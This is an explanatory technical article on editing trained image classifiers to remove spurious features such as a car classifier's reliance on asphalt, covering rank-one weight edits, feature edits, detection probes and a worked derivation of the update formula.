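# Editing a trained classifier by rewriting its prediction rules, and its use for removing spurious features

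## What does it mean to edit a classifier's prediction rules?

Editing a classifier's prediction rules means directly changing a trained model's weights, or the features it computes, so that it treats one concept in its input differently, without collecting a new dataset or retraining it from scratch. The technique came to image classifiers from image generators. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, changed the weights of a network that generates pictures of churches so that it drew treetops in place of the tops of towers. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, applied the same kind of change to networks that label photographs. The literature on editing classifiers is still small compared with that on editing language models. Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for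 Classifier Editing*, still described editing for image classification as little studied.

The faults that editing is meant to repair can cause harm. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes skin-cancer classifiers that associate band-aids with benign lesions, because band-aids appeared mostly beside benign lesions in the training photographs. It also cites pneumonia classifiers that turned out to predict which hospital system had taken the X-ray. A simpler example is a car classifier that relies on asphalt.

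### The car and the asphalt

A classifier takes an input, here a photograph, and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. The label with the highest score is its prediction. The photograph passes through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match the labels of the training photographs.

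A layer's representation of an input is the vector of numbers it computes from that input. The convolutional networks common in image work compute one such vector for each location on a coarse grid laid over the picture, so the patch of road under the car has its own vector. One can split the network at any layer into two functions. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, call the part before the split the feature extractor $a$ and the part after it the model head $\tilde f$, so the prediction for a photograph $x$ is $\tilde f(a(x))$. Because the head receives only $a(x)$, editing $a(x)$ changes everything downstream.

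Researchers commonly assume that a concept such as "asphalt" corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. If $h$ is that direction, the product $h^\top a(x)$ roughly measures how strongly the layer represents asphalt. Pahde and colleagues use this product to find images that contain an unwanted concept. The assumption is only partly true, because the directions of different concepts often overlap.

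Santurkar and colleagues use "prediction rule" to mean a dependence of a classifier's prediction on a particular concept in the input. The rule is a regularity in how the output varies with the input, not a line of code. If a classifier relies on asphalt to recognise cars, for example, its score for "car" drops when the road surface is changed and the car is not. A classifier trained mostly on photographs of cars on bare roads may therefore label a car correctly on a dry street and mislabel the same car after a snowfall. Kim and Do give a similar example from real classifiers, which learn the rule "vehicle plus snow means snowplow" from training data with too few snowy photographs and then label buses in snow as snowplows.

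Asphalt is a spurious feature for this classifier: it predicts the label in the training data but is no part of what "car" means, so it can fail elsewhere. The body of the car is a core feature. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) puts the difference formally, for the problem of choosing algorithms, though the definition carries over to images. Split the input into $z_{\text{core}}$ and $z_{\text{spurious}}$, and let $y$ be the thing to predict. In training, $z_{\text{spurious}}$ carries information about $y$ even once $z_{\text{core}}$ is fixed. In deployment it carries none:

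$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(training)}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(deployment)}.$$

Asphalt helps the classifier on photographs where the car is small, blurred or half hidden. If the body of the car were always in plain view, it would be enough to determine the label, and asphalt would add nothing even in training. This fits an explanation in the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), that models tend to pick up a spurious feature when the relevant ones are noisier.

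According to the same survey, whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task, not on how strong the correlation is. In its example of a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds, the lake behind a bird is spurious if the labels are supposed to describe the bird, but relevant if they are supposed to describe the habitat. Some spurious correlations come from how people collected the data, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. Others hold in the world, such as the correlation between cars and asphalt. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that a correlation with no causal link behind it can still be stable and useful. A car classifier used only in a dry city might benefit from relying on asphalt for years, so calling that rule wrong is a judgement about where the classifier will be used.

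### Collecting data and training again

The usual remedy is to collect photographs of cars on snow, sand and gravel and train the model further on them. Santurkar and colleagues have two objections to this, the first being that such photographs are hard to get. They give the example of a classifier that associates cows with grass. Breaking that association requires pictures of cows in unusual places, such as beaches.

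Their second complaint is that data specify the wanted behaviour only indirectly. A designer who wants the classifier to ignore the road surface cannot state this in a dataset. She can only supply examples and hope that the classifier learns the intended rule, and models pick up unintended rules even from carefully curated data. The survey on shortcuts attributes this to the training data, which contain images and labels but no instructions for getting from one to the other. It is also unclear how far the training would generalize. Santurkar and colleagues ask whether a model trained further on cars with wooden wheels would then recognize scooters or trucks with such wheels.

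Scarcity of data is the weaker of the two objections to retraining, at least for changes as simple as a new road surface. Santurkar and colleagues create images of snowy roads by pasting snow texture over the road in an existing photograph or by automatically restyling the road across a whole dataset. The same methods could supply images for retraining. The indirectness of retraining is harder to overcome because adding more photographs doesn't remove it.

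Later papers raise further objections to cleaning data and retraining. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, stress the manual labour of cleaning data as well as the computation involved. Bareeva and colleagues observe that cleaning can introduce new biases and that partial retraining can strengthen unlabelled shortcuts. The person who notices the fault is often a user who did not train the model, and *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) questions whether retraining is viable for such users.

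### What an edit changes

An edit is a targeted change to a trained model's weights or internal features, made with no new training set and at most a handful of examples. Santurkar and colleagues used one example for their snow edit. They took a photograph of a police van, marked the road by hand, and replaced it with snow texture. The original and altered pictures form an exemplar. They changed the weights of one layer so that it maps the vectors for snow to the output it used to produce for asphalt. Later layers then receive the features of a road where the picture has snow. The method does not use the label "police van", and the hope is that the edit also helps the model classify buses and cars on snow.

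After this edit, the classifier treats snow as a road surface, but it still uses road surfaces as evidence for a car. It is no better at recognizing a car parked on sand. "Editing" can also mean a more drastic change that stops the later layers from using the ground at all.

Methods also differ in what they change. A weight edit, like the one just described, changes numbers stored in a layer. Bau et al. and Santurkar et al. both restrict it to a rank-one update, which acts along a single input direction. The edited model takes no more computation to run than the original.

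A feature edit leaves the weights alone and intervenes on $a(x)$ as it passes from one layer to the next. For the car classifier, one would estimate the asphalt direction from photographs with and without asphalt, and subtract that component from every representation before the head receives it. Kim and Do, who offer their method in both forms, object that shifting features leaves the rules encoded in the weights as they were. For a correction that is the same for every image, the distinction is thinner than that. Let $v$ be the asphalt direction, with length one, and $W$ the weights of the next layer. Then

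$$W(a - v v^\top a) = (W - W v v^\top)\,a,$$

so anyone can fold the subtraction into the weights once and for all, and the resulting weight change is itself of rank one. The two come apart when the correction depends on the image. Bareeva and colleagues apply theirs only if, say, the classifier has predicted a certain class or a detector has found the unwanted concept, and no fixed change to $W$ reproduces a correction that switches on and off.

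A coefficient edit requires a model whose rules people can read. In a generalized additive model, the prediction is a sum of separate curves, one for each input feature, and a person can redraw a curve. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents a tool for this and shows how physicians could smooth a model's estimate of the risk of dying from pneumonia so that it rises gradually between ages 81 and 87. For photographs, a concept bottleneck model, defined in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), first predicts named concepts and then computes the label from those alone. Suppose its score for "car" were 2.0 times "wheels" plus 1.5 times "windscreen" plus 0.8 times "asphalt". The edit would replace 0.8 with zero.

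Ordinary networks have no such number to delete. *Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that even when some combination of neurons predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to change the activations to alter only that concept. However, the original concept bottleneck design requires concept labels for the entire training set, which *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) calls a key limitation.

### What an edit has to achieve

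Research on model editing requires an edit to be reliable, general and local, and *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines these requirements for image classifiers. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the model's prediction for a photograph $x$ before the edit, and $f(x;\theta^{(e)})$ its prediction after. The edit is reliable if it corrects the case that prompted it, so that $f(x;\theta^{(e)})=y$ for the photograph $x$ with correct label $y$. It generalizes if the edited model also gives the right label for every photograph in the neighbourhood $\mathcal N(x,y)$ of that case. It is local if $f(x';\theta^{(e)})=f(x';\theta)$ for every photograph $x'$ outside the neighbourhood, even where the original prediction was wrong. *BalancEdit* (2025), which concerns models that take images and text together, adds the requirement that earlier edits still hold after later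 ones.

Whether an edit counts as successful depends on which images are included in the neighbourhood. Yang, Huang and colleagues count images as neighbours if they are similar in meaning, for example because they share a category, and one group in their benchmark consists of volleyballs that the model mistook for basketballs. Santurkar and colleagues want an edit to affect every occurrence of the concept, whatever the class. If an edit made on a police van changes the prediction for a bus in the snow, they count the change as a success. Someone who limited the neighbourhood to police vans would count the same change as a failure of locality. Figures for "generalization" from different papers may therefore measure different things.

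Even when the boundary is agreed, generalization and locality can conflict. Suppose the editor wants all vehicles on snow labelled correctly and maps snow to asphalt wherever it occurs. The classifier gets better at recognizing cars and buses, but it loses legitimate evidence for two of its other labels, "ski" and "snowplow". Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that their edit may be the wrong one when some classes cannot be recognized without snow. The editor can limit the change to snow that looks very much like the snow in the exemplar. This preserves the evidence for skis, but the classifier again mislabels a bus in a blizzard as a snowplow.

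Bareeva and colleagues separate two causes of such damage. First, a concept can be spurious for one class and valid for another. A classifier should not use the stripes on show-jumping hurdles to recognize horses, but it needs stripes to recognize zebras. Second, a concept may be useless for every class but share its direction with a useful one. If the layer represents snow and white paintwork by similar vectors, an edit aimed at snow also alters how the model processes white cars, and judging better which classes need snow would not prevent this. *Post-hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) calls this collateral damage and tries to reduce it by separating the directions before editing.

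A comparison by Yang, Huang and colleagues suggests that the conflict is general, not specific to the snow example. They tested a range of editing methods by correcting one misclassified image at a time in vision transformers, a newer type of network than the convolutional ones used in 2021. Most methods fixed the given image nearly every time, but achieving high generalization and high locality together was much harder. Fixing the given image is therefore weak evidence that an edit is good. They report that their own method struck the best balance of those they compared, but for it and two of the other methods, changing fewer weights improved locality but reduced generalization.

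### Knowing which rule is wrong

Nearly all of this assumes that someone has already found the fault. Santurkar and colleagues explicitly address the case where the designer knows about the undesirable correlation. Yang, Huang and colleagues criticize the 2021 method for this requirement. They note that the designer has to supply the new concept (snow), its location in the image, and the familiar concept to map it to (asphalt), and argue that people often lack some of this information in practice.

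Their alternative needs only a misclassified photograph and its correct label. These are easier to supply, but they give the method less information. If the photograph shows a car on snow, the label "car" does not indicate whether the snow, the angle or the poor light caused the error, so the edit may correct the prediction for a reason unrelated to the snow. The method of Yang, Akhtar and colleagues can work from a single pair of images, one with the unwanted feature and one with it removed, but whoever removes the feature must know what it is.

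A few recent methods relax the assumption. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) breaks a classifier's representations into candidate concepts and ranks them by how likely they are to be spurious. It uses class labels on a separate set of audit images but needs no labels for the bias. It works best when the classifier makes enough mistakes on the audit set. If the audit set shows cars only on dry roads, the classifier would make few mistakes, and its reliance on asphalt could go unnoticed until it is used on images of cars in snow.

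## How does a designer find the rule that needs changing?

A designer cannot discover that a classifier relies on asphalt by testing it on photographs that include no snowy roads, but she can make the missing photographs by editing the ones she has. Santurkar and colleagues automated this with a probe that changes one concept in many existing images, leaves the rest of each image alone, and counts how many more mistakes the classifier makes. They treat the altered images as counterfactuals, which show roughly what each photograph would have looked like if, say, the road had been snowy.

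### Restyling one concept at a time

The designer first locates the concept in the images. Santurkar and colleagues used two existing segmentation models, which are networks that assign a concept to each pixel of an image. The first recognizes 182 concepts and the second 1,230. For example, a pixel is classified as grass if the first model gives grass a probability of at least 0.80. The threshold for the second model is 0.15, and they chose both thresholds by inspecting the results. An image counts as containing grass if at least 100 of its pixels are classified as grass. This is only about 0.2% of the area of the pictures they used from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

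Next comes style transfer, a technique that redraws one image in the texture of another. They applied it only to the grass pixels, with 14 styles such as snow, gravel, wood and graffiti, and three texture images for each style. Finally they ran the classifier on both versions. For a class $c$, a concept $k$ and a style $s$, the drop in accuracy is

$$\Delta(c,k,s)=\text{Acc}(\text{images of } c \text{ with } k)-\text{Acc}(\text{the same images, } k \text{ restyled as } s),$$

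and its average over styles indicates how much the classifier relied on the concept. The probe needs no training and no labels beyond those already in the dataset. One style took less than eight hours on a single graphics card.

Altering grass reduced the accuracy of VGG16, a convolutional network, by 25% on "croquet ball" but had no effect on "collie". A designer can also keep the class constant and compare the effects of altering different concepts. "Groom" depended on dresses, "race car" on roads, and "tench", a fish, on people, presumably because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. Networks trained on the same photographs can differ a great deal. Altering trees reduced accuracy on "three-toed sloth" by more than 30% for ResNet-50, another convolutional network, but by less than 5% for VGG16. The designer therefore has to probe the network she intends to edit rather than infer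 the rule from the training data.

Each figure is based on few photographs. ImageNet's test set has about 50 per class, so a 25% drop on croquet balls amounts to a dozen photographs at most. Santurkar and colleagues give confidence intervals for their averages, but a search over so many pairs of class and concept will turn up some large drops by chance.

A large drop in accuracy also doesn't mean the rule is wrong. Restyling the dog in a photograph of a poodle will hurt accuracy, as it should. When Santurkar and colleagues reused the pipeline as a test suite for edits, they checked the results by hand and removed pairs like this one. Whether "groom" should depend on dresses is likewise up to the designer. If she decides it shouldn't, the probe has already produced exemplars for a weight edit, with the altered region marked.

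### Is it the rule or the restyling?

A restyled lawn looks unlike anything in the training photographs, so the network might make mistakes on it even if it doesn't use grass to recognize croquet balls.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) shows how severe this problem can be with a cruder alteration, blacking out small square patches of ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 quickly changed its predictions, even when the researchers blacked out the least important patches first. As they added more black squares, the network increasingly predicted "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton", because it was classifying the squares instead of the original subject.

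Style transfer is gentler than that, but the choice of texture matters. Making plants floral reduced accuracy on the class "damselfly" by 15% more than making them snowy did, and across concepts, graffiti and autumn colours reduced accuracy more than wood or metal. The texture would probably matter less if accuracy fell only because the original plants were gone, but a floral texture may hide the plants more thoroughly than snow does. It may also count as evidence for another class.

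The contrast between croquet balls and collies only partly answers this worry. Restyled grass is equally odd behind both, but a croquet ball is smaller than a collie, so the restyling probably covers much more of the croquet pictures. The sloth comparison has a similar weakness. Both networks were given the same altered trees, but ResNet-50 may just be less robust to strange textures than VGG16.

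Separating the two explanations requires comparing images that have gone through the same processing. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues did this for backgrounds in *Noise or Signal* (2020). They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds, taken either from the same class as the object or from a random class. Both versions have rough edges and traces of the old background, but only the random-class version has scenery unrelated to the label.

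In five networks trained on ImageNet, accuracy fell by 19 to 35 percentage points between the original photographs and the ones with random backgrounds, but by only 6 to 14 points between same-class and random backgrounds. Using same-class backgrounds as the control therefore removed more than half of the apparent reliance on the background in each network. Some of the reliance it removed may have been genuine, because the classes are so broad that a hen pasted onto the sea from a photograph of an albatross has also lost its usual background.

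The equivalent for the probe would be to restyle grass with the texture of different grass. The drop then splits in two:

$$\text{Acc}(\text{original})-\text{Acc}(\text{snow})=\big[\text{Acc}(\text{original})-\text{Acc}(\text{other grass})\big]+\big[\text{Acc}(\text{other grass})-\text{Acc}(\text{snow})\big].$$

The first bracket is the loss caused by the processing, and the second is a fairer estimate of the rule's effect. Santurkar and colleagues report only the total. Even the second bracket combines two effects, because replacing grass with snow removes the evidence that grass provided and may add evidence for "ski". A designer needs to separate these effects if she wants to know whether her car classifier depends on asphalt, but not if she only wants it to work in snow.

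Retraining is another possible control. Jain and colleagues retrained their ResNet on images with half the patches blacked out, and missing patches then disturbed its predictions much less. But retraining produces a different network from the one the designer wants to repair.

Image classifiers rely on an object's surroundings even under stricter test conditions. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto backgrounds that ranged from those of closely related classes to those of remote ones. Every image in the comparison was a composite, so pasting alone can't explain a trend among them. In all 35 models they tried, accuracy fell from the nearest backgrounds to the farthest, by roughly 9 to 19 points. The decline remained after they adjusted for the object's size and position and for visible seams. The result did depend on the distance measure, which they derived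 from the weights of image classifiers. Distances based on word meanings gave differently shaped curves.

An average like this doesn't show that VGG16 needs grass to recognize croquet balls. Without the grass-on-grass control, the probe's figures are better for choosing which concepts to investigate than for measuring how much the network uses them. If the artificial texture causes the errors, editing with an exemplar made with that texture may correct the network's response to style transfer but do little for real snow.

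### Removing patches from a vision transformer

Vision transformers allow a cleaner test because a designer can remove part of an image without filling the gap. A transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a vector, or token, that also records the patch's position. It can run with some tokens missing, whereas a convolutional network needs a complete image. When Jain and colleagues removed patches this way, the transformer mostly kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image gone.

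Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, built a detector on this property. Their transformers divide each image into 196 tokens. They remove one token at a time and record how far the network's confidence in the correct class falls,

$$\Delta_k=\hat y-\hat y_{-k},$$

where $\hat y$ is the confidence with every token present and $\hat y_{-k}$ the confidence without token $k$. Then they take the box that human annotators drew around the object, and divide the largest fall outside it by the largest fall inside:

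$$\text{M-TSI}=\frac{\max_{k\,\in\,\text{outside}}\Delta_k}{\max_{k\,\in\,\text{inside}}\Delta_k}.$$

A value above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the object. A companion index uses averages instead of maxima. The method needs the boxes but no altered images.

On ImageNet, Kang and colleagues used high index values to find watermarks that influenced the networks' predictions of the class, and sports photographs where the player mattered more to the prediction than the ball. The index also varied with how a network was trained. On images that all their transformers classified correctly, it averaged 0.64 for a network trained with labels and 0.35 for one of the same design that had learned its features without labels, using a method called DINO.

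The index works poorly for small objects. Ping-pong balls, pucks and space bars had the highest average index values among correctly classified images, but a ping-pong ball may fill only a single token, and it is reasonable for a network to recognize a space bar by the keyboard around it. Kang and colleagues accept that "outside the box" is only a stand-in for "spurious", and they have not checked the index against known spurious features. They compared it with a test that adds noise inside or outside the object, and the two agreed on between 59.5% and 79.5% of images, depending on the network and the version of the index. Two coin flips would agree half the time, so the lower end of that range is weak support for the index.

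Removing one token at a time works better for some rules than for others. If asphalt fills forty patches, removing one may hardly change the classifier's confidence, because thirty-nine remain. The method should therefore detect reliance on a watermark more easily than reliance on a road. Style transfer is better suited to roads because it changes the whole road at once. A designer could combine the two methods by removing every token that a segmentation model labels as road. This would test the classifier's reliance on asphalt without introducing an artificial texture, but it would work only in transformers.

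Kang and colleagues also tried their method on mammograms. They fine-tuned three transformers to classify invasive breast masses and compared the influence of tokens inside and outside the breast area. The influential tokens lay in breast tissue in some images and outside the breast in others, for example in chest fat, which Kang and colleagues count as a spurious feature. They show several example images but don't count how often this happens or test whether the classifier fails when the chest fat looks different. A radiologist might still use a map of the influential tokens to decide which predictions to distrust.

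The map gives a location in one image, but a weight edit also needs a replacement for what is there. A person can supply one for a watermark by painting out the mark, but it is much less obvious what should replace chest fat. Kang and colleagues stop at detection and leave intervention to future work.

### Traces of the camera

Restyling works only for concepts that someone has named, and a token map helps only if the cue sits in a particular place. Some cues meet neither condition. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied vision encoders, networks that turn images into representations for other systems to use. They found that how similar two photographs' representations are depends partly on what the photographs show, but also on how they were taken and processed. For example, the camera model and JPEG compression settings leave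 faint patterns in the pixels that affect the representation.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, measure this in two ways. One is to train a linear classifier to predict the compression setting or the camera from an encoder's representations. Success well above chance shows that the information is present, but not that it affects any label. For the second test they label a photograph by finding its nearest neighbours among the representations of labelled images, and they do this twice. In the first run, images of the correct class share the test photograph's compression setting and all other images have a different one. In the second run they swap the settings. The score is the difference in accuracy,

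$$\Delta_p=\left|A_{\text{pos-same}}-A_{\text{neg-same}}\right|.$$

The images are processed in both runs, so this test has the kind of control that the grass experiment lacks. The test also gives another reason to add such a control to the grass experiment, since restyling a lawn probably overwrites any traces the camera left in those pixels.

The traces become useful to a network because they correlate with the subjects of photographs. Photographs of football, for instance, tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. To test this explanation, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed ImageNet's training images, tied each class to one of 22 JPEG settings with varying strictness, and trained a new ResNet-50 each time. As the tie became stricter, compression interfered more with the labels, and the representations carried more information about resizing and camera make,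 even though the experiment had not tied either of these to the classes.

JPEG compression leaves no region to mask, so the usual recipe for an edit doesn't quite fit. Exemplars are easy to make, though, because saving one photograph at two compression settings gives a pair that differs in nothing else. Stojnić and colleagues used a more involved method than a single exemplar. They put a linear layer after the frozen encoder and trained it against a classifier that predicts the JPEG setting, so that the classifier fails while each representation stays close to the original. With detectors that search a network's internal components, a person can delete the component directly.

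Such a layer can be folded into the weights that follow it, like the subtraction of an asphalt direction, but training it required recompressed ImageNet images with known settings rather than a handful of examples. The layer reduced sensitivity to compression and other traces, and ordinary accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. On test sets of corrupted photographs, sketches and other unusual renderings, the encoders that had been most sensitive improved most. Encoders such as DINOv2, which had not been very sensitive to begin with, sometimes did worse.

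## How does a rank-one weight change rewrite a rule?

The snow edit uses an exemplar (a police van on asphalt and the same van on snow) to compute new weights for one layer of the network. The method for computing them comes from Bau and colleagues, who treat a layer as a memory that stores pairs of vectors and worked out how to overwrite one pair while changing the others as little as possible.

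### A layer as a memory

If we ignore its nonlinear parts for now, a layer multiplies the vector that enters it at one location, the key $k$, by the weight matrix $W$ and returns the value $v=Wk$. In a car classifier, the layer turns the key for a patch of asphalt into a value that the later layers use. The matrix therefore acts as a lookup table, a role researchers have studied since the early 1970s under the name linear associative memory.

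The lookup is exact if the stored keys all have length one and are at right angles to each other. One can then build the matrix by multiplying each value by its key and adding up the results:

$$W=\sum_i v_i k_i^\top .$$

Multiplying this matrix by $k_j$ gives $v_j$, because $k_i^\top k_j=0$ for every other key. This kind of memory can store as many pairs as a key has entries.

Keys in a trained network aren't so tidy. Wet asphalt and dry asphalt presumably have similar keys, and since every location in every photograph produces one, there are far more keys than entries. The memory has to compromise, and the standard compromise is the matrix with the smallest total squared error:

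$$W_0=\arg\min_W\sum_i\lVert v_i-Wk_i\rVert^2 .$$

If the keys form the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values the columns of $V$, the minimizer $W_0$ satisfies $W_0C=VK^\top$, where $C=KK^\top$ summarizes which directions the stored keys occupy and how strongly.

If $V$ stands for the values the layer already returns, $W_0$ reproduces them exactly, even though classifiers aren't trained to make their layers satisfy this equation. "Preserving the memory" then means keeping the layer's outputs unchanged.

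Only experiments can show whether keys correspond to anything a person would recognize. Bau and colleagues found that, in a generator of church pictures, locations matching a given key showed similar content across pictures. When they rendered a single value on its own, it produced a small recognizable shape.

### Overwriting one pair

Suppose the layer should return a new value $v_*$ for the key $k_*$. Bau and colleagues look for the matrix that does this exactly and otherwise keeps the squared error as low as possible:

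$$W_1=\arg\min_W\lVert V-WK\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Wk_*=v_* .$$

The usual way to solve such a problem is with Lagrange multipliers, one for each entry of $v_*$. With the multipliers collected in a column vector $\Lambda$, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W_1C=VK^\top+\Lambda k_*^\top .$$

The original weights satisfy $W_0C=VK^\top$. Subtracting that equation and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ on the right leaves

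$$W_1=W_0+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top .$$

The change is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. Nobody imposed this limit. It follows from asking for one new pair and the least disturbance to the rest. The requirement $W_1k_*=v_*$ then determines $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda=\frac{v_*-W_0k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

For any other key $k$, the layer's output changes by $\Lambda\,(k_*^\top C^{-1}k)$. Written out, this is

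$$(W_1-W_0)\,k=(v_*-W_0k_*)\cdot s(k),\qquad s(k)=\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The edit therefore adds the same correction to every output, scaled by a share $s(k)$ that depends on the key. The share is 1 for $k_*$ and 0 for a key whose output the edit doesn't change. It can also be negative, which moves the output in the opposite direction. Only the size and sign of the correction can vary between keys, so a rank-one update cannot give snow and ice corrections that differ in any other way.

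The shares depend on $k_*$ and $C$ but not on the new value, so a designer could calculate which photographs an edit to "snow" will affect before deciding what snow should map to. Bau and colleagues did something similar to illustrate their edits. They ranked 1,000 generated pictures by how strongly they matched the update direction and showed the top ones.

### An example with two numbers

Let each key have two entries, the first measuring snow and the second asphalt. The key for open snow is $(1,0)$, for bare asphalt $(0,1)$, and for a road with patchy snow $(1,1)$. The layer starts as the identity matrix, so it returns each key unchanged. The designer wants the layer to treat snow as asphalt, so $k_*=(1,0)$ and $v_*=(0,1)$.

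Suppose the stored keys are patchy snow and open snow. Then

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

This gives $C^{-1}k_*=(1,-1)$ and $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*=1$, so $\Lambda=(0,1)-(1,0)=(-1,1)$. The new weights are

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

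Open snow now maps to $(0,1)$, as intended, and patchy snow still maps to $(1,1)$.

Updating along $k_*$ without $C^{-1}$ would also remap open snow. But patchy snow has a snow entry of 1, so it would receive the full correction and come out as $(0,2)$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ changes the update's direction so that it doesn't affect patchy snow, the other stored key.

The correct update maps bare asphalt, $(0,1)$, to $(1,0)$, so the layer now returns for asphalt exactly what it used to return for snow. This happens because asphalt was not among the stored keys, and the method only protects the keys recorded in $C$. The cruder update happens to leave asphalt unchanged.

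Adding asphalt to the stored keys helps, but with three keys in two dimensions, no rank-one update can change the output for the edited key without also changing it for asphalt or patchy snow. The error is split equally between those two if asphalt appears once, but nearly all of it falls on patchy snow if asphalt appears a hundred times.

| Key | Before | Without $C^{-1}$ | With $C^{-1}$, asphalt not stored | With $C^{-1}$, asphalt stored once | With $C^{-1}$, asphalt stored 100 times |
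| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open snow (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Patchy snow (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.01, 1.99) |
| Bare asphalt (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.01, 0.99) |

So how well the update preserves the layer's output for a key depends on how common the key is, not how much it matters. If a rare road sign has a key similar to the one for snow, the least-squares solution will change the output for the sign to preserve the outputs for common scenery. Keys in real layers have hundreds of entries, which gives them more room to differ than in this example, but there are also far more keys.

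### From a matrix to a working layer

Most layers in an image network are convolutions, which combine information from neighbouring locations. Bau and colleagues apply the scheme to these layers by reshaping the weights into a matrix. In their example, the layer receives 512 numbers at each location and returns 256, and each key affects a 3 × 3 patch of output locations. The value for one key is therefore a vector of $256\times3\times3=2304$ numbers, and the matrix has 2,304 rows and 512 columns. A rank-one edit with a fixed direction has only 2,304 free parameters, the entries of $\Lambda$, while the whole layer has about 1.18 million weights.

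Nonlinear steps are a bigger obstacle. After the multiplication, a typical layer normalizes the result and sets negative numbers to zero, so the formula for $\Lambda$ no longer applies. Bau and colleagues keep the direction $C^{-1}k_*$ and adjust $\Lambda$ by gradient descent until the layer's final output is close to $v_*$. The direction remains useful because it acts before the nonlinear steps. For a key with a share of zero, the multiplication gives the same result as before, whatever $\Lambda$ is, so the layer's final output is also unchanged.

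A patch of snow or a church dome also covers many locations, each with a slightly different key. An edit can use one update direction per key, which raises its rank, or compress the keys into a single direction that represents what they share. To find this shared direction, Bau and colleagues let the user mark the same kind of object in several pictures. When they replaced domes with trees, an edit based on several pictures correctly changed 49% of the dome pixels, compared with 40% for an edit based on one.

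They also compared their method with an otherwise similar edit that could change one layer's weights freely, without the constraint on direction. To measure unintended change, they scored how different two pictures looked in the parts that the edit was supposed to leave alone.

| Edit to the generator | Success, constrained | Success, unconstrained | Unintended change, constrained | Unintended change, unconstrained |
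| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domes to spires (dome pixels changed) | 92% | 81% | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Domes to trees (dome pixels changed) | 49% | 41% | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Closed lips to smiles (faces smiling) | 84% | 91% | 0.04 | 0.30 |

For domes, the constrained edit was better on both counts. For faces, the unconstrained edit produced more smiles but changed the rest of the picture far more, and human judges found its pictures more realistic than the constrained ones in only 7% of comparisons. The spire edit used ten directions, so the benefit doesn't require a rank of exactly one.

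Even with the directions fixed, the search procedure affects the result. Bau and colleagues preferred to train the layer freely and, every ten steps, project the accumulated change back onto the allowed directions. Optimizing $\Lambda$ directly gave unintended changes of 0.10 to 0.14 on the same three edits. Both procedures search the same set of weight changes, so they must have ended at different points in it. One likely reason is the size of $\Lambda$, which multiplies every nonzero share.

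Another generator edit involved kitchen pictures, in which the generator had learned to pair bright windows with bright reflections on tables. Bau and colleagues took 15 pairs of scenes that differed only in their windows and searched for a rank-one change that would swap bright reflections for dim ones. In the edited generator, adding a window made the reflections fainter. This edit is closer to rewriting a prediction rule than replacing domes is, because it changes how one part of a picture depends on another. However, they found its direction by optimization, not from the formula $C^{-1}k_*$.

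### Turning the method around for classifiers

Editing a generator changes the pictures it produces. For example, a person can copy the features of a tree and assign them to the key for a dome. The goal of editing a classifier is instead to make the network respond to an unfamiliar picture as it would to a familiar one. Santurkar and colleagues therefore take the keys from the exemplar's altered photograph, just before the layer they intend to edit, and the values from its original photograph, just after that layer.

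To find the relevant locations, they shrink the mask that marks the road until it matches the layer's coarser grid. They then solve

$$\min_\Lambda\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\big\lVert v^*_{ij}-f(k^*_{ij};W')\big\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad W'=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}u)^\top ,$$

where $S$ is the set of marked locations, $f$ is the whole layer including its nonlinear steps, and $u$ is the direction the snow keys have most in common (their top eigenvector). With several exemplars, $S$ includes the marked locations from all of them.

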